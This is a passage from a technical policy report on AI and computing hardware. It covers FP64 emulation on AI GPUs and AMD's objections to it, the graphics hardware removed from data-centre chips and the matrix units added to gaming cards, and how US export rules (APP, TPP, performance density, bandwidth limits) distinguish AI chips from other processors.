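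Stencils, the kernels that update grid points from their neighbours, are more promising because they perform more operations on each number. The seven-point update performs eight operations per point. If the B300 converted each point only once, its conversion rate of 0.39 trillion numbers per second would allow about 3.1 trillion operations per second. That is more than twice the native speed, though less than the 4 trillion that memory allows. This estimate leaves out the time needed to reassemble the results. Nobody has yet measured this on a full simulation, but Matsuoka plans to do so for a later paper. Świrydowicz and colleagues doubt that most stencils can be turned into dense matrix multiplications.

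Conversion and reassembly both slow emulated Fourier transforms. Matsuoka earlier projected that the B300 would take about 18 milliseconds for a transform of 1,024 points in each of three dimensions, but now expects 63 to 87. This is 1.3 to 1.9 times as fast as the B300's native FP64 circuits, but moving the data through memory would take only 12.9 milliseconds. The older B200 has almost the same memory bandwidth and enough FP64 hardware to use it, so it could in principle finish in about 13 milliseconds without emulation. Matsuoka believes that restoring fast INT8 and adding his conversion circuit would cut the B300's time to between 16 and 23.5 milliseconds. Some users could avoid the transform. According to the web page *Ozaki scheme*, NVIDIA has developed an alternative to the Fourier method for simulating incompressible fluids.

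### AMD's objections

AMD, the main critic of emulation, sells an alternative, the MI430X, which has much faster native FP64 than Rubin. Kampman (2026) reports in *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* that AMD used its criticisms to promote this chip at the SC26 conference in November. Świrydowicz and colleagues conclude by recommending investment in chips like the MI430X. NVIDIA has the opposite interest, because emulation lets it sell one AI chip to both the AI and scientific markets. RIKEN sells no chips, but its researchers developed Scheme II and the software that AMD tested.

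AMD's broadest objection is that emulation suits less than 10 per cent of scientific computing. Of the 11 applications and benchmarks that Świrydowicz and colleagues examined, only Linpack consists mainly of dense double-precision matrix multiplication. That is 9 per cent, but the programs are not a random sample. They include a benchmark that mainly tests memory, and no quantum chemistry programs. NVIDIA chose its examples from chemistry and materials science, where dense matrices are common. A fairer estimate would weight programs by the computing time they use at real centres, but neither company provides one. AMD is probably right that most programs gain little, but the minority that gain may use more than 10 per cent of computing time.

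The second complaint is that emulation uses more memory. Multiplying two matrices with 40,960 rows and columns takes 37.5 GB for the inputs and the result, and INT8 emulation with 16 moduli raises this to about 120 GB, roughly three times as much. FP8 emulation needs even more: at 32,768 rows, it used about 98 GB of working space on top of the roughly 25 GB for the matrices, or five times as much memory in total. This is a problem for scientists whose data already fills a GPU's memory.

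Software can reduce memory use by calculating the result in blocks and reusing the same working space for each. Uchino and colleagues recommend keeping the sums long and dividing only the rows and columns of the output, which reduces speed only slightly. RIKEN's software also needs less working space than it did. Uchino and colleagues calculated in March 2026 that FP8 emulation of a 16,384-row multiplication would need 55 GB, but AMD measured about 25 GB with a version from July. Current software therefore roughly triples memory use for one large multiplication, but the method doesn't inherently require that much.

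AMD's arguments about accuracy have changed. In January, AMD's Nicholas Malaya warned that emulation "starts to break down" for ill-conditioned problems, where small errors in the input cause large errors in the answer, according to TechBriefly (2026). AMD's November research, which Malaya co-wrote, found no such effect on matrix multiplication. With enough moduli, emulated results stayed close to native ones however ill-conditioned the matrices were. They were also identical to the last bit on all three GPUs tested, while native results differed between GPUs. This helps scientists who need to reproduce a calculation on another machine.

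Emulation did fail when the entries within a matrix varied widely in size. Świrydowicz and colleagues multiplied the columns of A by random powers of two between 2⁻ᵐ and 2ᵐ and divided the matching rows of B by the same powers, which leaves the exact product unchanged. Native FP64 gave the same answer as before. Emulation lost accuracy even at modest values of m and became badly inaccurate from about m = 34, where the largest and smallest factors differ by 68 bits, more than the roughly 62 that 16 INT8 moduli can represent.

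The test used a fixed number of moduli, without NVIDIA's accuracy check. Such matrices need up to about 2m extra bits by the formula of Schwarz and colleagues, so NVIDIA's software should detect this and either use more slices or switch to native FP64. The result would then be accurate but slow to compute. Gülen (2026) reports that Dan Ernst, who runs NVIDIA's supercomputing products, says emulation is at least as accurate as the tensor cores' own FP64 mode. That is plausible for the software with its safeguards, but not for emulation with a fixed number of moduli.

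Malaya also objects that emulation departs from IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. The standard distinguishes +0 from −0 and has special values for infinity and for invalid results such as 0 ÷ 0. Schwarz and colleagues concede that their software treats −0 as 0 and cannot emulate inputs with infinities or invalid values. The software scans the matrices for infinities and invalid values before multiplying, so they should not silently corrupt a result. The missing −0 matters less, but a program that relies on it would behave differently.

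Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that sells neither NVIDIA's nor AMD's chips, is testing when NVIDIA's emulation is safe and efficient, and how the range of values in a matrix affects its speed (*Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation*). AMD plans to keep FP64 hardware for the near future because several industries it serves cannot compromise on precision, according to TechNews' *AMD 重申 FP64 不退位，混合精準度成 HPC 未來核心策略* (2026).

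### Buying the same chips as AI developers

If emulation succeeds widely, simulation users will, like AI developers, want fast low-precision matrix units and plenty of HBM. Matsuoka notes that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science, already names Ozaki emulation as the fallback for accurate simulation on AI chips.

Successful emulation would make AI computing harder to restrict separately. A regulator could no longer assume that a chip without FP64 hardware is useless to science, and any limit on low-precision arithmetic would slow emulated simulations proportionally. Halving Rubin's FP8 speed, for example, would halve its FP8 emulation ceiling to about 237 trillion operations per second. Chemists who multiply large dense matrices are already close to this situation. Some of them could use cards with GDDR if a rule exempted those cards, but the cards'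 smaller memories would limit the size of the problems, and emulation tightens that limit.

Scientists who depend on sparse solvers or Fourier transforms still need enough native FP64 hardware to keep up with memory, and more FP8 speed does almost nothing for them. As long as they remain a large enough market to justify chips like the MI430X, a rule could in principle still allow them a machine with strong FP64 and weak low-precision arithmetic. The MI430X itself does not fit that description, because it is also a capable AI chip.

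## What AI chips dropped from graphics and what gaming chips took from AI

Since 2020 NVIDIA and AMD have removed most of the graphics hardware from their leading data-centre GPUs, which now run games very poorly. Gaming cards, however, have gained matrix units, which many new games rely on. Gamers would therefore lose almost nothing if they could not buy AI accelerators, but it is hard to make a gaming card useless for AI without making it worse for games.

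### The hardware behind one frame

A gaming GPU draws each frame in several stages. AMD's diagram of RDNA 2, a gaming design from 2020, shows the main circuits involved.

1. Geometry: the vector units place the triangles' corners on the screen, and a geometry processor joins them up and discards triangles that the player cannot see.
2. Rasterising: the rasteriser finds the pixels that each triangle covers.
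3. Shading and texturing: the vector units run the shaders that colour the pixels, and the texture units supply the surface images.
4. Ray tracing: for realistic shadows and reflections, the GPU follows rays of light through the scene. Software first sorts the triangles into a tree of nested boxes, and ray-tracing units find the boxes that a ray passes through. With a million triangles the tree is about 20 levels deep, so a ray typically needs tens of tests instead of a million.
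5. Blending: the render back ends, which NVIDIA calls ROPs, work out which surface is in front, mix in transparent ones, and write the pixels to memory.
6. Display: the display engine sends the finished frame to the monitor.

AI and simulation also use the vector units, but they have almost no use for the rasteriser, the ray-tracing units, the render back ends or the display engine.

### What the A100 and H100 lost

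NVIDIA's Ampere generation of 2020 included separate chips for data centres and games. NVIDIA (2020) explains that the A100 has no display connectors, ray-tracing cores or video encoder because it is meant for servers. The gaming chip, the GA102, has all three (NVIDIA). The A100 kept its texture units and has 432, compared with the V100's 320. Texture units are part of the streaming multiprocessors, so adding more multiprocessors also added texture units.

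The H100 of 2022 also lacks ray-tracing cores and a display output, and most of its cores cannot run graphics programs. According to NVIDIA (2022), only two of its texture processing clusters, each a pair of streaming multiprocessors, can run vertex, geometry and pixel shaders. The version on a standard plug-in card has 57 clusters with 256 vector cores each, so only 512 of its 14,592 cores, or 3.5 per cent, can run these shaders.

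Geekerwan, a Chinese YouTuber, tested this version in games. The H100, which cost more than $30,000, scored 2,681 points in 3DMark Time Spy, a standard graphics benchmark. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H100 Hopper Compute GPU Benchmarked in Games, Found Lacking* compares this with 2,710 points for the Radeon 680M, the graphics unit built into an AMD laptop processor.

Digital Trends puts the average score of the RTX 4090, then NVIDIA's top gaming card, at 30,353, which is 11 times the H100's score, although the RTX 4090 has only 12 per cent more vector cores. TechSpot reports that in the game Red Dead Redemption 2, the H100 ran at under 30 frames per second at a resolution of 1,920 by 1,080, and at only 8 at 2,560 by 1,440. Geekerwan had to install an RTX 4090 beside the H100 to connect a monitor.

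Part of this result is due to NVIDIA not tuning the H100's drivers for games. But better drivers could not make up the difference, because shaders would still have only 512 cores to run on, and the H100 has 24 ROPs compared with the RTX 4090's 176.

Two kinds of graphics work depend on data centres. Film studios often render with ordinary CUDA programs, which bypass the graphics circuits and can run on all of the H100's cores. Cloud gaming services such as NVIDIA's GeForce NOW draw games on remote servers and stream the video to players, so they need data-centre cards with full graphics hardware. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that some data-centre GPUs still have ray-tracing cores, so a rule could treat such cards differently from the H100.

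### AMD's split and partial reunion

AMD's gaming and data-centre GPUs once shared an architecture called GCN. AMD introduced RDNA for games in 2019 and CDNA for AI and scientific computing in 2020. In its CDNA white paper, AMD justifies specialised designs by their efficiency. The first CDNA chip, the MI100, had no hardware for rasterising, blending or display output, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Announces the Instinct MI100 GPU, CDNA Breaks 10 TFLOPS Barrier*. AMD kept the video-decoding circuits because neural networks that recognise objects often work on video.

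Four years later AMD announced that it would merge the two lines under the name UDNA. Jack Huynh, head of its computing and graphics business, explained why in an interview for Tom's Hardware's *AMD announces unified UDNA GPU architecture* (2024). Separate designs had let AMD tune each line more finely, but software developers had to choose between them. AMD had also changed the memory system between generations of RDNA, which undid earlier software tuning.

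NVIDIA's CUDA works on all its GPUs, and Huynh put the number of CUDA developers at four million. A student can write an AI program on an NVIDIA gaming card and later run it in a data centre. AMD wanted the same advantage, so it has a commercial reason to make gaming cards better at AI.

The merger was partly complete by 2026. AMD still uses the CDNA name for its latest AI accelerator, the MI455X, but ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* reports that the chip's CDNA 5 architecture adopts the basic structure of RDNA's vector units. Earlier CDNA chips handled threads in groups of 64 and took four clock cycles to run one instruction for a whole group, while CDNA 5 handles groups of 32 in one cycle. If only 20 threads in a group have work to do, the instruction now takes one cycle instead of four.

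HWCooling's *What can Instinct MI455X tell us about RDNA 5 GPUs?* places CDNA 5 roughly halfway between AMD's current gaming architecture, RDNA 4, and its next one, RDNA 5. AMD has confirmed that RDNA 5 will power Sony's PlayStation 6 and Microsoft's next console, Project Helix, but has not announced a date for RDNA 5 graphics cards. Harper (2026), in *Sorry Radeon Fans, AMD May Hold RDNA 5 Until Late 2027*, relays a leaker's estimate of late 2027. Nasir (2026), in *AMD's RDNA 5 gaming GPUs are coming late next year*, reports similar dates from card manufacturers.

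A regulator therefore cannot rely on an architecture's name to tell AI chips from gaming chips. The graphics circuits remain a better guide, because AMD can share vector units between the two lines without putting a rasteriser or display engine into an AI server chip.

### How AI upscaling works

NVIDIA has included tensor cores in its RTX gaming cards since it launched them in 2018. AMD was slower to add similar hardware. RDNA 2 ran neural networks on its ordinary shader hardware, and RDNA 3 added matrix instructions that mostly made better use of existing FP16 units. Mujtaba's *AMD RDNA 4 Architecture Deep-Dive* lists AI cores among the main features of RDNA 4, which AMD released in 2025.

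Games use the tensor cores mainly for DLSS, NVIDIA's family of neural networks for graphics. Its oldest function is upscaling, in which the GPU draws a small image and a network enlarges it. For a screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels (4K), the process can work like this:

1. The game draws the frame at 1,920 by 1,080, which is 2.1 million pixels instead of 8.3 million. It shifts the camera by a fraction of a pixel each time, so that successive frames capture slightly different points.
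2. The game gives the network this image, the distance to the surface at each pixel, and motion vectors, which record how far each point has moved since the last frame.
3. The software shifts the previous full-size image along the motion vectors to line it up with the new frame.
4. The network combines the two images. It keeps old detail where the images match and uses mostly new pixels where an object has just come into view.
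5. The game adds text and menus at full size.

The GPU draws as many pixels in four frames as one 4K frame contains, so much of the detail in a still scene comes from pixels it drew. The network has to estimate more of the detail when things move quickly.

### Frame generation and neural rendering

Frame generation adds whole frames between those that the GPU draws:

1. The GPU finishes two consecutive frames and holds back the second.
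2. The software estimates how each part of the image moves between them. The game's motion vectors cover solid objects, while a comparison of the two images also picks up shadows and reflections, which can move differently from the surfaces they fall on.
3. A network uses this information to create one or more frames in between.
4. The card shows the first frame, the generated frames and the second frame at equal intervals.

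DLSS 4, which NVIDIA released in January 2025, can generate three frames for each one the GPU draws, so a game that draws 60 frames per second shows 240. Movement looks smoother, but the game still responds to the player only 60 times a second, and holding back a frame adds a short delay.

DLSS also makes ray tracing more practical. Games can trace only a few rays per pixel, which leaves the image speckled, and a network called Ray Reconstruction removes the speckles. According to NVIDIA's *Gamescom 2026* (2026), the company released a new version for 30 games in August 2026.

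With DLSS 5, neural networks have begun to change how a scene looks as well as filling in missing pixels. NVIDIA (2026) calls the method 3D-guided neural rendering and says it adds lifelike skin, shadows and lighting. It first appeared on 3 September 2026 in the basketball game NBA 2K27, and it works on all RTX 50 cards and through GeForce NOW. *NVIDIA DLSS 5 Launches Thursday With NBA 2K27, Here’s What To Expect* (Killian, 2026) describes it as a new paradigm for computer graphics.

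That may prove right, but few games use it so far. In October NVIDIA announced a model that runs twice as fast, along with support for Hogwarts Legacy and for laptops with its RTX Spark chip (NVIDIA's *DLSS 5 Comes To Hogwarts Legacy & RTX Spark* (2026)). A third game, Where Winds Meet, is due to follow.

Consoles are also adopting AI upscaling. Sony's PlayStation 5 Pro, released in late 2024, has its own AI upscaler. Nintendo's Switch 2, released in June 2025, uses an NVIDIA chip with tensor cores and supports DLSS. A limit on matrix units in consumer chips would therefore affect consoles as well as expensive graphics cards.

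### The RTX 5090 beside data-centre GPUs

The table compares the RTX 5090, NVIDIA's top gaming card, with three generations of its data-centre GPUs. Compute speeds are dense throughput in trillions of operations per second, with running sums kept in FP32. Link speeds include both directions.

| | RTX 5090 (2025) | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | Rubin (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 210 | 312 | 989 | 4,000 |
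| FP8 | 419 | – | 1,979 | 17,500 |
| FP4 | 1,676 | – | – | 35,000 |
| Memory, GB | 32 | 40 | 80 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 1.8 | 1.6 | 3.35 | 19.2 |
| Link to other GPUs, TB/s | 0.13 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3 |

The RTX 5090 is fairly close to the original A100, a leading AI chip released only five years earlier, except in its links to other chips. Rubin is about 20 times as fast as the RTX 5090 in FP16 and FP4. AMD's MI455X is in the same class as Rubin. AMD lists it with 432 GB of memory, 23.3 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s links to other chips. A rack of 72 MI455X GPUs reaches 2.9 million trillion FP4 operations per second, or about 40,000 trillion per GPU.

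NVIDIA already slows the RTX 5090's matrix units in a way that affects AI more than games. With FP16 inputs, the card reaches 419 trillion operations per second if the running sums are also in FP16, but only half that if they are in FP32. Training generally needs FP32 sums, while the small networks in games often do not. The RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with the same chip design, has no such limit. On the RTX 5090, the limit does not apply to FP4, so it will restrict training less as developers learn to train in 4 bits.

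Linking many RTX 5090s is possible but inefficient. In the earlier example, eight Rubin GPUs shared one layer of a large network, and each had to perform 4.4 trillion operations and send 470 million bytes. An RTX 5090 would take 21 milliseconds to do the arithmetic and at least 7 milliseconds to send the data over PCI Express, which carries 64 billion bytes per second in each direction. Eight cards in one server could therefore work together reasonably well, but their combined FP16 speed is only 42 per cent of a single Rubin's.

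A larger group of cards has to communicate between servers. If each card had a network connection of 100 billion bits per second, the same exchange would take 38 milliseconds, almost twice as long as the arithmetic. Faster networks exist, but they add to the cost of a cluster that already needs about 20 cards to replace one Rubin GPU. The RTX 5090 is poorly suited to training the largest models, though it works well for running small models and adapting them to new tasks.

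### What games would lose without matrix units

In January 2025, NVIDIA demonstrated the combined effect of its networks by running Cyberpunk 2077 on an RTX 5090 in 4K with fully ray-traced lighting. The game ran at fewer than 30 frames per second without DLSS and at about 240 with it. DLSS 4 generates three of every four frames, so the GPU was drawing about 60 per second, roughly double the rate without upscaling. NVIDIA chose an unusually demanding game and its heaviest settings. Games that already run fast at full resolution gain much less.

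Upscaling would take longer if a rule slowed or removed the matrix units. Suppose a 4K frame takes 30 milliseconds to draw, of which 28 depend on the number of pixels and 2 do not. Drawing a quarter of the pixels takes 7 + 2 = 9 milliseconds, and the upscaling network adds 1 millisecond, for a total of 10. The RTX 5090's matrix units can run an 8-bit network about eight times as fast as its vector units, so without them the network would take about 8 milliseconds and the whole frame about 17.

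| Hardware for the network | Network, ms | Whole frame, ms | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix units at full speed | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Matrix units at half speed | 2 | 11 | 91 |
| Matrix units at a quarter of full speed | 4 | 13 | 77 |
| Vector units only | 8 | 17 | 59 |
| No upscaling | – | 30 | 33 |

Halving matrix speed lowers this game's frame rate by 9 per cent, while an AI program limited by matrix arithmetic would run half as fast. A moderate cap on matrix speed would therefore hurt AI more than games. Even without matrix units, the game would run faster with upscaling than without it. It could also use an older upscaler such as AMD's FSR 3, which has no neural network and runs well on vector units, though its images tend to flicker and blur more.

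Neural rendering makes games more dependent on matrix units because it needs larger networks. If the network took 4 milliseconds at full speed, the game would run at 77 frames per second. Halving the speed of the matrix units would reduce this to 59. On vector units the network would take 32 milliseconds, and the game would run at 24 frames per second, slower than drawing every pixel the ordinary way. A cap that seems harmless for the games of 2025 could harm later games if effects like those of DLSS 5 spread.

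Removing the matrix units would also leave a card with considerable AI capacity. The RTX 5090's vector units perform 105 trillion FP16 operations per second, not far below the 125 trillion of the tensor cores in the V100, which NVIDIA sold for AI training in 2017. Generating text for one user would hardly slow down. Memory limits the RTX 5090 to 117 tokens per second for Qwen-2.5-7B, and that rate requires only about 1.8 trillion operations per second, less than 2 per cent of what the vector units can do.

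Limiting memory would affect text generation more directly. The RTX 5080 runs the same games as the RTX 5090 with half as much memory, so most gamers could manage with 16 GB. But 16 GB is enough for a 4-bit model with about 25 billion parameters, and neural networks in games also need some of the card's memory. A rule against fast links, which NVIDIA's gaming cards already lack, would preserve the gap between gaming cards and AI accelerators without reducing what a single card can do.

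## How export rules tell AI chips from other processors

US export rules are the largest practical attempt to identify AI chips by their datasheet figures. Since 2022 the government has tried criteria based on arithmetic speed, the speed of links between chips, arithmetic speed per unit of chip area, and memory bandwidth. These criteria reliably cover powerful AI chips, but also cover some simulation chips, general-purpose processors and gaming cards. To avoid restricting most gaming cards, the government also had to consider how a manufacturer designs and markets a chip.

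### Adjusted peak performance

Earlier limits on computer exports targeted supercomputers, which governments use to simulate weapons. For over a decade the official formula counted operations on short numbers as well as long ones. In 2006 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), dropped the short ones. Cheap processors had gained instructions for sound and video that handled short numbers quickly, and counting these overstated a computer's scientific capability by up to a factor of two. The new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP), counts only floating-point operations of 64 bits or more:

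APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … for every processor in the computer

R is a processor's FP64 speed in trillions of operations per second. The weight W is 0.9 for the vector processors of traditional supercomputers and 0.3 for other processors. With a weight of 0.3, the APP of some current hardware is:

- 0 for a TPU, which has no FP64 hardware;
- 20 for one H100;
- 28 for the GPUs in a rack of 72 B300s;
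- 86 for one MI430X.

APP is a reasonable measure of a computer's capacity for simulation, but not for AI. In 2006 exporters could ship a computer with an APP of up to 0.75 to most countries without a licence, and by 2023 the limit had risen to 70. One MI430X exceeds the 2023 limit, but all the GPUs in a rack of B300s combined do not. A single B300, at about 0.4, is below even the 2006 limit.

### Total processing performance and link speed

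In October 2022 the bureau introduced a measure that counts short numbers again. It is now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) bases a chip's total processing performance (TPP) on its speed and bit length. Speed is the highest peak rate the manufacturer advertises for multiply-accumulates, each counted as two operations, without any gain from skipping zeros. Bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication, so a tensor core that multiplies FP16 numbers and adds the products in FP32 counts as 16-bit. If a chip supports several formats, the highest TPP among them is used.

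The 2022 rule covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB/s. The link condition was intended to single out chips meant for large clusters, and no gaming card came close to 600 GB/s.

NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for China. It reduced their link bandwidth to 400 GB/s and left their low-precision arithmetic unchanged. It also cut the H800's FP64 speed, which did not affect the chip's TPP.

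The H800's slower links had a limited effect on AI training. In the earlier example of eight GPUs sharing a layer of a large network, an H100 needs about 4.4 milliseconds for its arithmetic and 1.0 to exchange results. On an H800 the exchange takes 2.4 milliseconds, so the whole step takes about a quarter longer, or less if the software overlaps the two tasks. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek used a few thousand H800s and made up for the slower links by dividing the work among the chips more efficiently.

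### TPP in each number format

The next table shows each chip's speed multiplied by the format's length in bits. The MI300X is an AMD accelerator from 2023 with the same peak speeds as the later MI325X. The B300 figures are for the server version. The RTX 5090's FP16 and FP8 figures assume the running sums are also in FP16, which gives the highest speed. A dash means that the chip lacks the format or that its speed in that format is unconfirmed.

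| Chip | FP64 | FP32 | FP16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4,288 | 2,144 | 15,832 | 15,832 | – |
| MI300X | 10,458 | 5,229 | 20,918 | 20,918 | – |
| B300 | 77 | 2,400 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 56,000 |
| Rubin | 2,112 | 4,160 | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |
| MI430X | 18,432 | – | – | – | 36,800 |
| RTX 5090 | 102 | 3,360 | 6,704 | 6,704 | 6,704 |

Multiplying speed by bit length gives different formats the same score as long as halving the bit length doubles the speed, as it does on the H100. Rubin is more than twice as fast in FP8 as in FP16, so its TPP is 140,000 even for a buyer who needs FP16 and can use only 64,000.

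Rubin's TPP is 21 times that of the RTX 5090, so a regulator could easily set a threshold between today's AI accelerators and gaming cards. But the bureau set its threshold at 4,800, just under the leading AI chip of 2020, so both chips exceed it. A fixed threshold covers more ordinary hardware every year unless the government raises it.

The threshold can also cover a chip that only runs simulations. A TPP of 4,800 corresponds to 300 trillion operations per second in FP16 or 75 trillion in FP64. The bureau's definition applies to every bit length, including 64-bit, although its example mentions only 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. If AMD removed all the low-precision hardware from the MI430X, its FP64 units alone would give it a TPP of 18,432, nearly four times the threshold.

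Simulation chips need more circuit area than AI chips to reach the threshold. An FP64 operation counts four times as much toward TPP as an FP16 operation, but an FP64 multiplier takes up about 23 times the area. Reaching a given TPP in FP64 therefore takes roughly six times as much multiplier area as in FP16. Rubin's FP64 circuits, with a TPP of 2,112, would not trigger the rule on their own.

Covering simulation chips was not necessarily a mistake, because the bureau's stated reasons for the 2022 rule include both military AI and the use of large supercomputers to develop weapons of mass destruction. But TPP is too broad for a policy that aims to restrict only AI.

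### Performance density

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the link condition because it concluded that chips such as the A800 and H800 were almost as useful for training AI as the restricted chips. It kept TPP and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres. This area includes caches but excludes memory stacks and any silicon without modern three-dimensional transistors. A designer therefore cannot lower the density by attaching a large, cheap die from an old factory.

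The density measure stops chipmakers from getting round the TPP limit by splitting a design into smaller chips. The H100 has a logic area of 814 square millimetres and a density of 19. If NVIDIA split the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below the limit of 4,800, and buyers could use four times as many. But each chip would still have a density of 19. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the rule also adds up the TPP of all the chips on one circuit board.

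For chips designed or marketed for data centres, the 2023 rule has two levels:

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | full licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | full licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | advance notice |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | advance notice |

In 2023 the government usually refused full licences for China. Advance notice requires the exporter to tell the bureau at least 25 days before the first shipment, and the government can object. A chip with a TPP below 1,600 is exempt from both requirements at any density, so ten chips with a tenth of the H100's capacity each would be exempt if a buyer mounted them on separate boards.

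NVIDIA designed three data-centre cards for China to stay just below these limits:

| Card | TPP | Logic area, mm² | Performance density | Nearest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 294 | 5.3 | TPP of 1,600 |

The H20 uses the same large die as the H100 with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled. Disabling circuits lowers TPP, and it also lowers density because the disabled circuits still count towards the area. A manufacturer can therefore easily adapt an existing product, although this wastes silicon.

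### "Designed or marketed" for data centres

A TPP threshold of 1,600 would have covered many gaming cards, which the bureau did not want to control. It therefore exempted chips that have a TPP below 4,800 and are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". For gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more, exporters need only give advance notice before shipping to China, and they need no licence for most other countries.

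TPP and density are technical criteria that an engineer can calculate from a chip's speed and dimensions. The data-centre criterion is partly technical and partly commercial. According to CSET, officials and lawyers look for features such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and also read the manufacturer's press releases and datasheets.

The RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,285, so exporting it to China required advance notice. NVIDIA replaced it there with the RTX 4090D, which has fewer active cores and a TPP of 4,707. Reviewers found the new card about 5 per cent slower in games and 10 per cent slower in AI. The threshold therefore did little to reduce a single card's performance in either use.

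The RTX 4090D also shows how much the data-centre criterion matters. Its die is 609 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 7.7. It is free of these controls as a gaming card, but would need a full licence if NVIDIA marketed it for data centres. The L20 uses the same die design, but NVIDIA sells it for data centres, so it has only 41 per cent of the RTX 4090D's TPP. A Chinese company willing to put gaming cards in its servers could therefore buy more computing power per card than the L20 offers, though with less memory.

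NVIDIA later found a way to stay under a TPP of 4,800 that slowed games less. Its RTX 5090D of January 2025 kept all the RTX 5090's vector cores but ran its matrix units about 29 per cent slower, giving it a TPP of 4,750. In the earlier example of a game with AI upscaling, that cut would lower the frame rate from 100 to about 96.

### General-purpose processors above the threshold

The rule's list of chip types includes GPUs, TPUs and several others, but not central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run most software. But the list is not exhaustive, so a CPU that exceeds the thresholds also needs a licence or advance notice. In an analysis of more than 900 products, CSET found 13 Intel Xeon server processors that appeared to need advance notice for China. Three Prodigy processors from the start-up Tachyum appeared to need a full licence, as did Tesla's D1, which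 CSET also counts as a CPU.

These processors reach the thresholds because designers have added matrix units to them. If each core's matrix unit performs 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, as Intel's does, a server CPU with 64 cores running at 3 billion cycles per second would perform about 393 trillion such operations per second.

1. The chip performs 64 × 2,048 × 3 billion, or about 393 trillion operations per second.
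2. Its TPP is 393 × 8 = 3,146, which is above 2,400.
3. If its logic area is 1,500 square millimetres, its density is 2.1, which is above 1.6. The chip therefore needs advance notice.

Without the matrix units, the same cores perform about 256 8-bit operations per cycle, and the TPP falls to 393. CSET expects Intel and AMD to make versions for China by disabling these units. Intel similarly disabled a set of vector instructions on a 2021 processor, first through the chip's internal software and later by permanently changing the hardware. Disabling the matrix units would not affect most simulation programs, because the units work only on short numbers.

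CPU datasheets rarely state a peak speed for matrix arithmetic, so exporters have to calculate it. The result depends on whether they use the chip's normal clock speed or its faster boost speed. CSET found that the bureau had not said which one counts, so a product near a threshold could fall on either side of it.

Exempting CPUs would simplify the rule but would also give China more capacity for AI. Alibaba's cloud business advertises Intel's Xeon CPUs for running trained models, and running them on CPUs frees more of China's scarce AI chips for training. However, CSET warns that broad controls could push Chinese customers towards domestic CPUs. Intel earned 27 per cent of its 2023 revenue in China.

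### Limits on memory bandwidth

The government's measure, TPP, does not include memory, so the H20 scored low even though it was excellent for running trained models. Its TPP is 15 per cent of the H100's, but its memory bandwidth is higher, at 4,000 GB/s compared with 3,350. That raises its ceiling for generating text with Qwen-2.5-7B to about 261 tokens per second, compared with 218 for the H100.

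The government's first limit on memory, set in December 2024, applies to HBM stacks rather than processors, and covers those that deliver more than 2 GB/s per square millimetre. Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that exporters can generally still sell HBM2, but not HBM2E or later generations. The limit does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so it did not affect the H20. It mainly hurts Chinese companies that need to buy memory for accelerators they design themselves, whether for AI or simulation.

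In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Such bandwidth criteria can also affect gaming cards. That August NVIDIA released a second version of the RTX 5090D with memory bandwidth reduced from 1,792 GB/s to 1,344 GB/s and memory reduced from 32 GB to 24 GB, apparently because of the new limits.

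Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, the Bureau of Industry and Security considers licences for China case by case, instead of normally refusing them, if a chip's arithmetic performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s. The bandwidth figure includes GDDR and HBM but not SRAM on the processor itself, so the bandwidth limit would not restrict a chip like the Groq 3 LPU.

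The limits fit two existing products closely. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* calculates a TPP of 15,832 for NVIDIA's H200 and 20,800 for AMD's MI325X. Their bandwidths are 4,800 GB/s and 6,000 GB/s respectively. The bureau names both chips as examples. The US government takes 25 per cent of the revenue from H200 sales.

The bandwidth limit also restricts chips used for simulation. On the seven-point grid update, a chip at the limit of 6,500 GB/s can perform at most 3.25 trillion operations per second, about a third of Rubin's 9.6 trillion. A version of the MI430X with only FP64 hardware would have a TPP of 18,432, which is within the TPP limit, but its memory bandwidth of 23,300 GB/s would exceed the bandwidth limit. A physicist in China would therefore find it harder to buy a chip built only for simulation than an H200, which is far better for AI.

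### Tests and sales conditions

The January rule also makes it harder for manufacturers to design chips to get around the limits. A chip qualifies only if customers in the United States could already buy it when the bureau published the rule. Exports of a product to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers, measured in total TPP. Tom's Hardware concludes that these conditions rule out versions made specially for China, and that smaller companies will struggle because they first need substantial American sales.

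Exporters also have to prove that their figures are correct by having an independent American laboratory test a sample from each shipment. The laboratory, which may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale, confirms the TPP, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and amount of memory packaged with the processor. Testing can confirm that a chip meets the technical limits, but the sales conditions don't depend on what the chip can compute.

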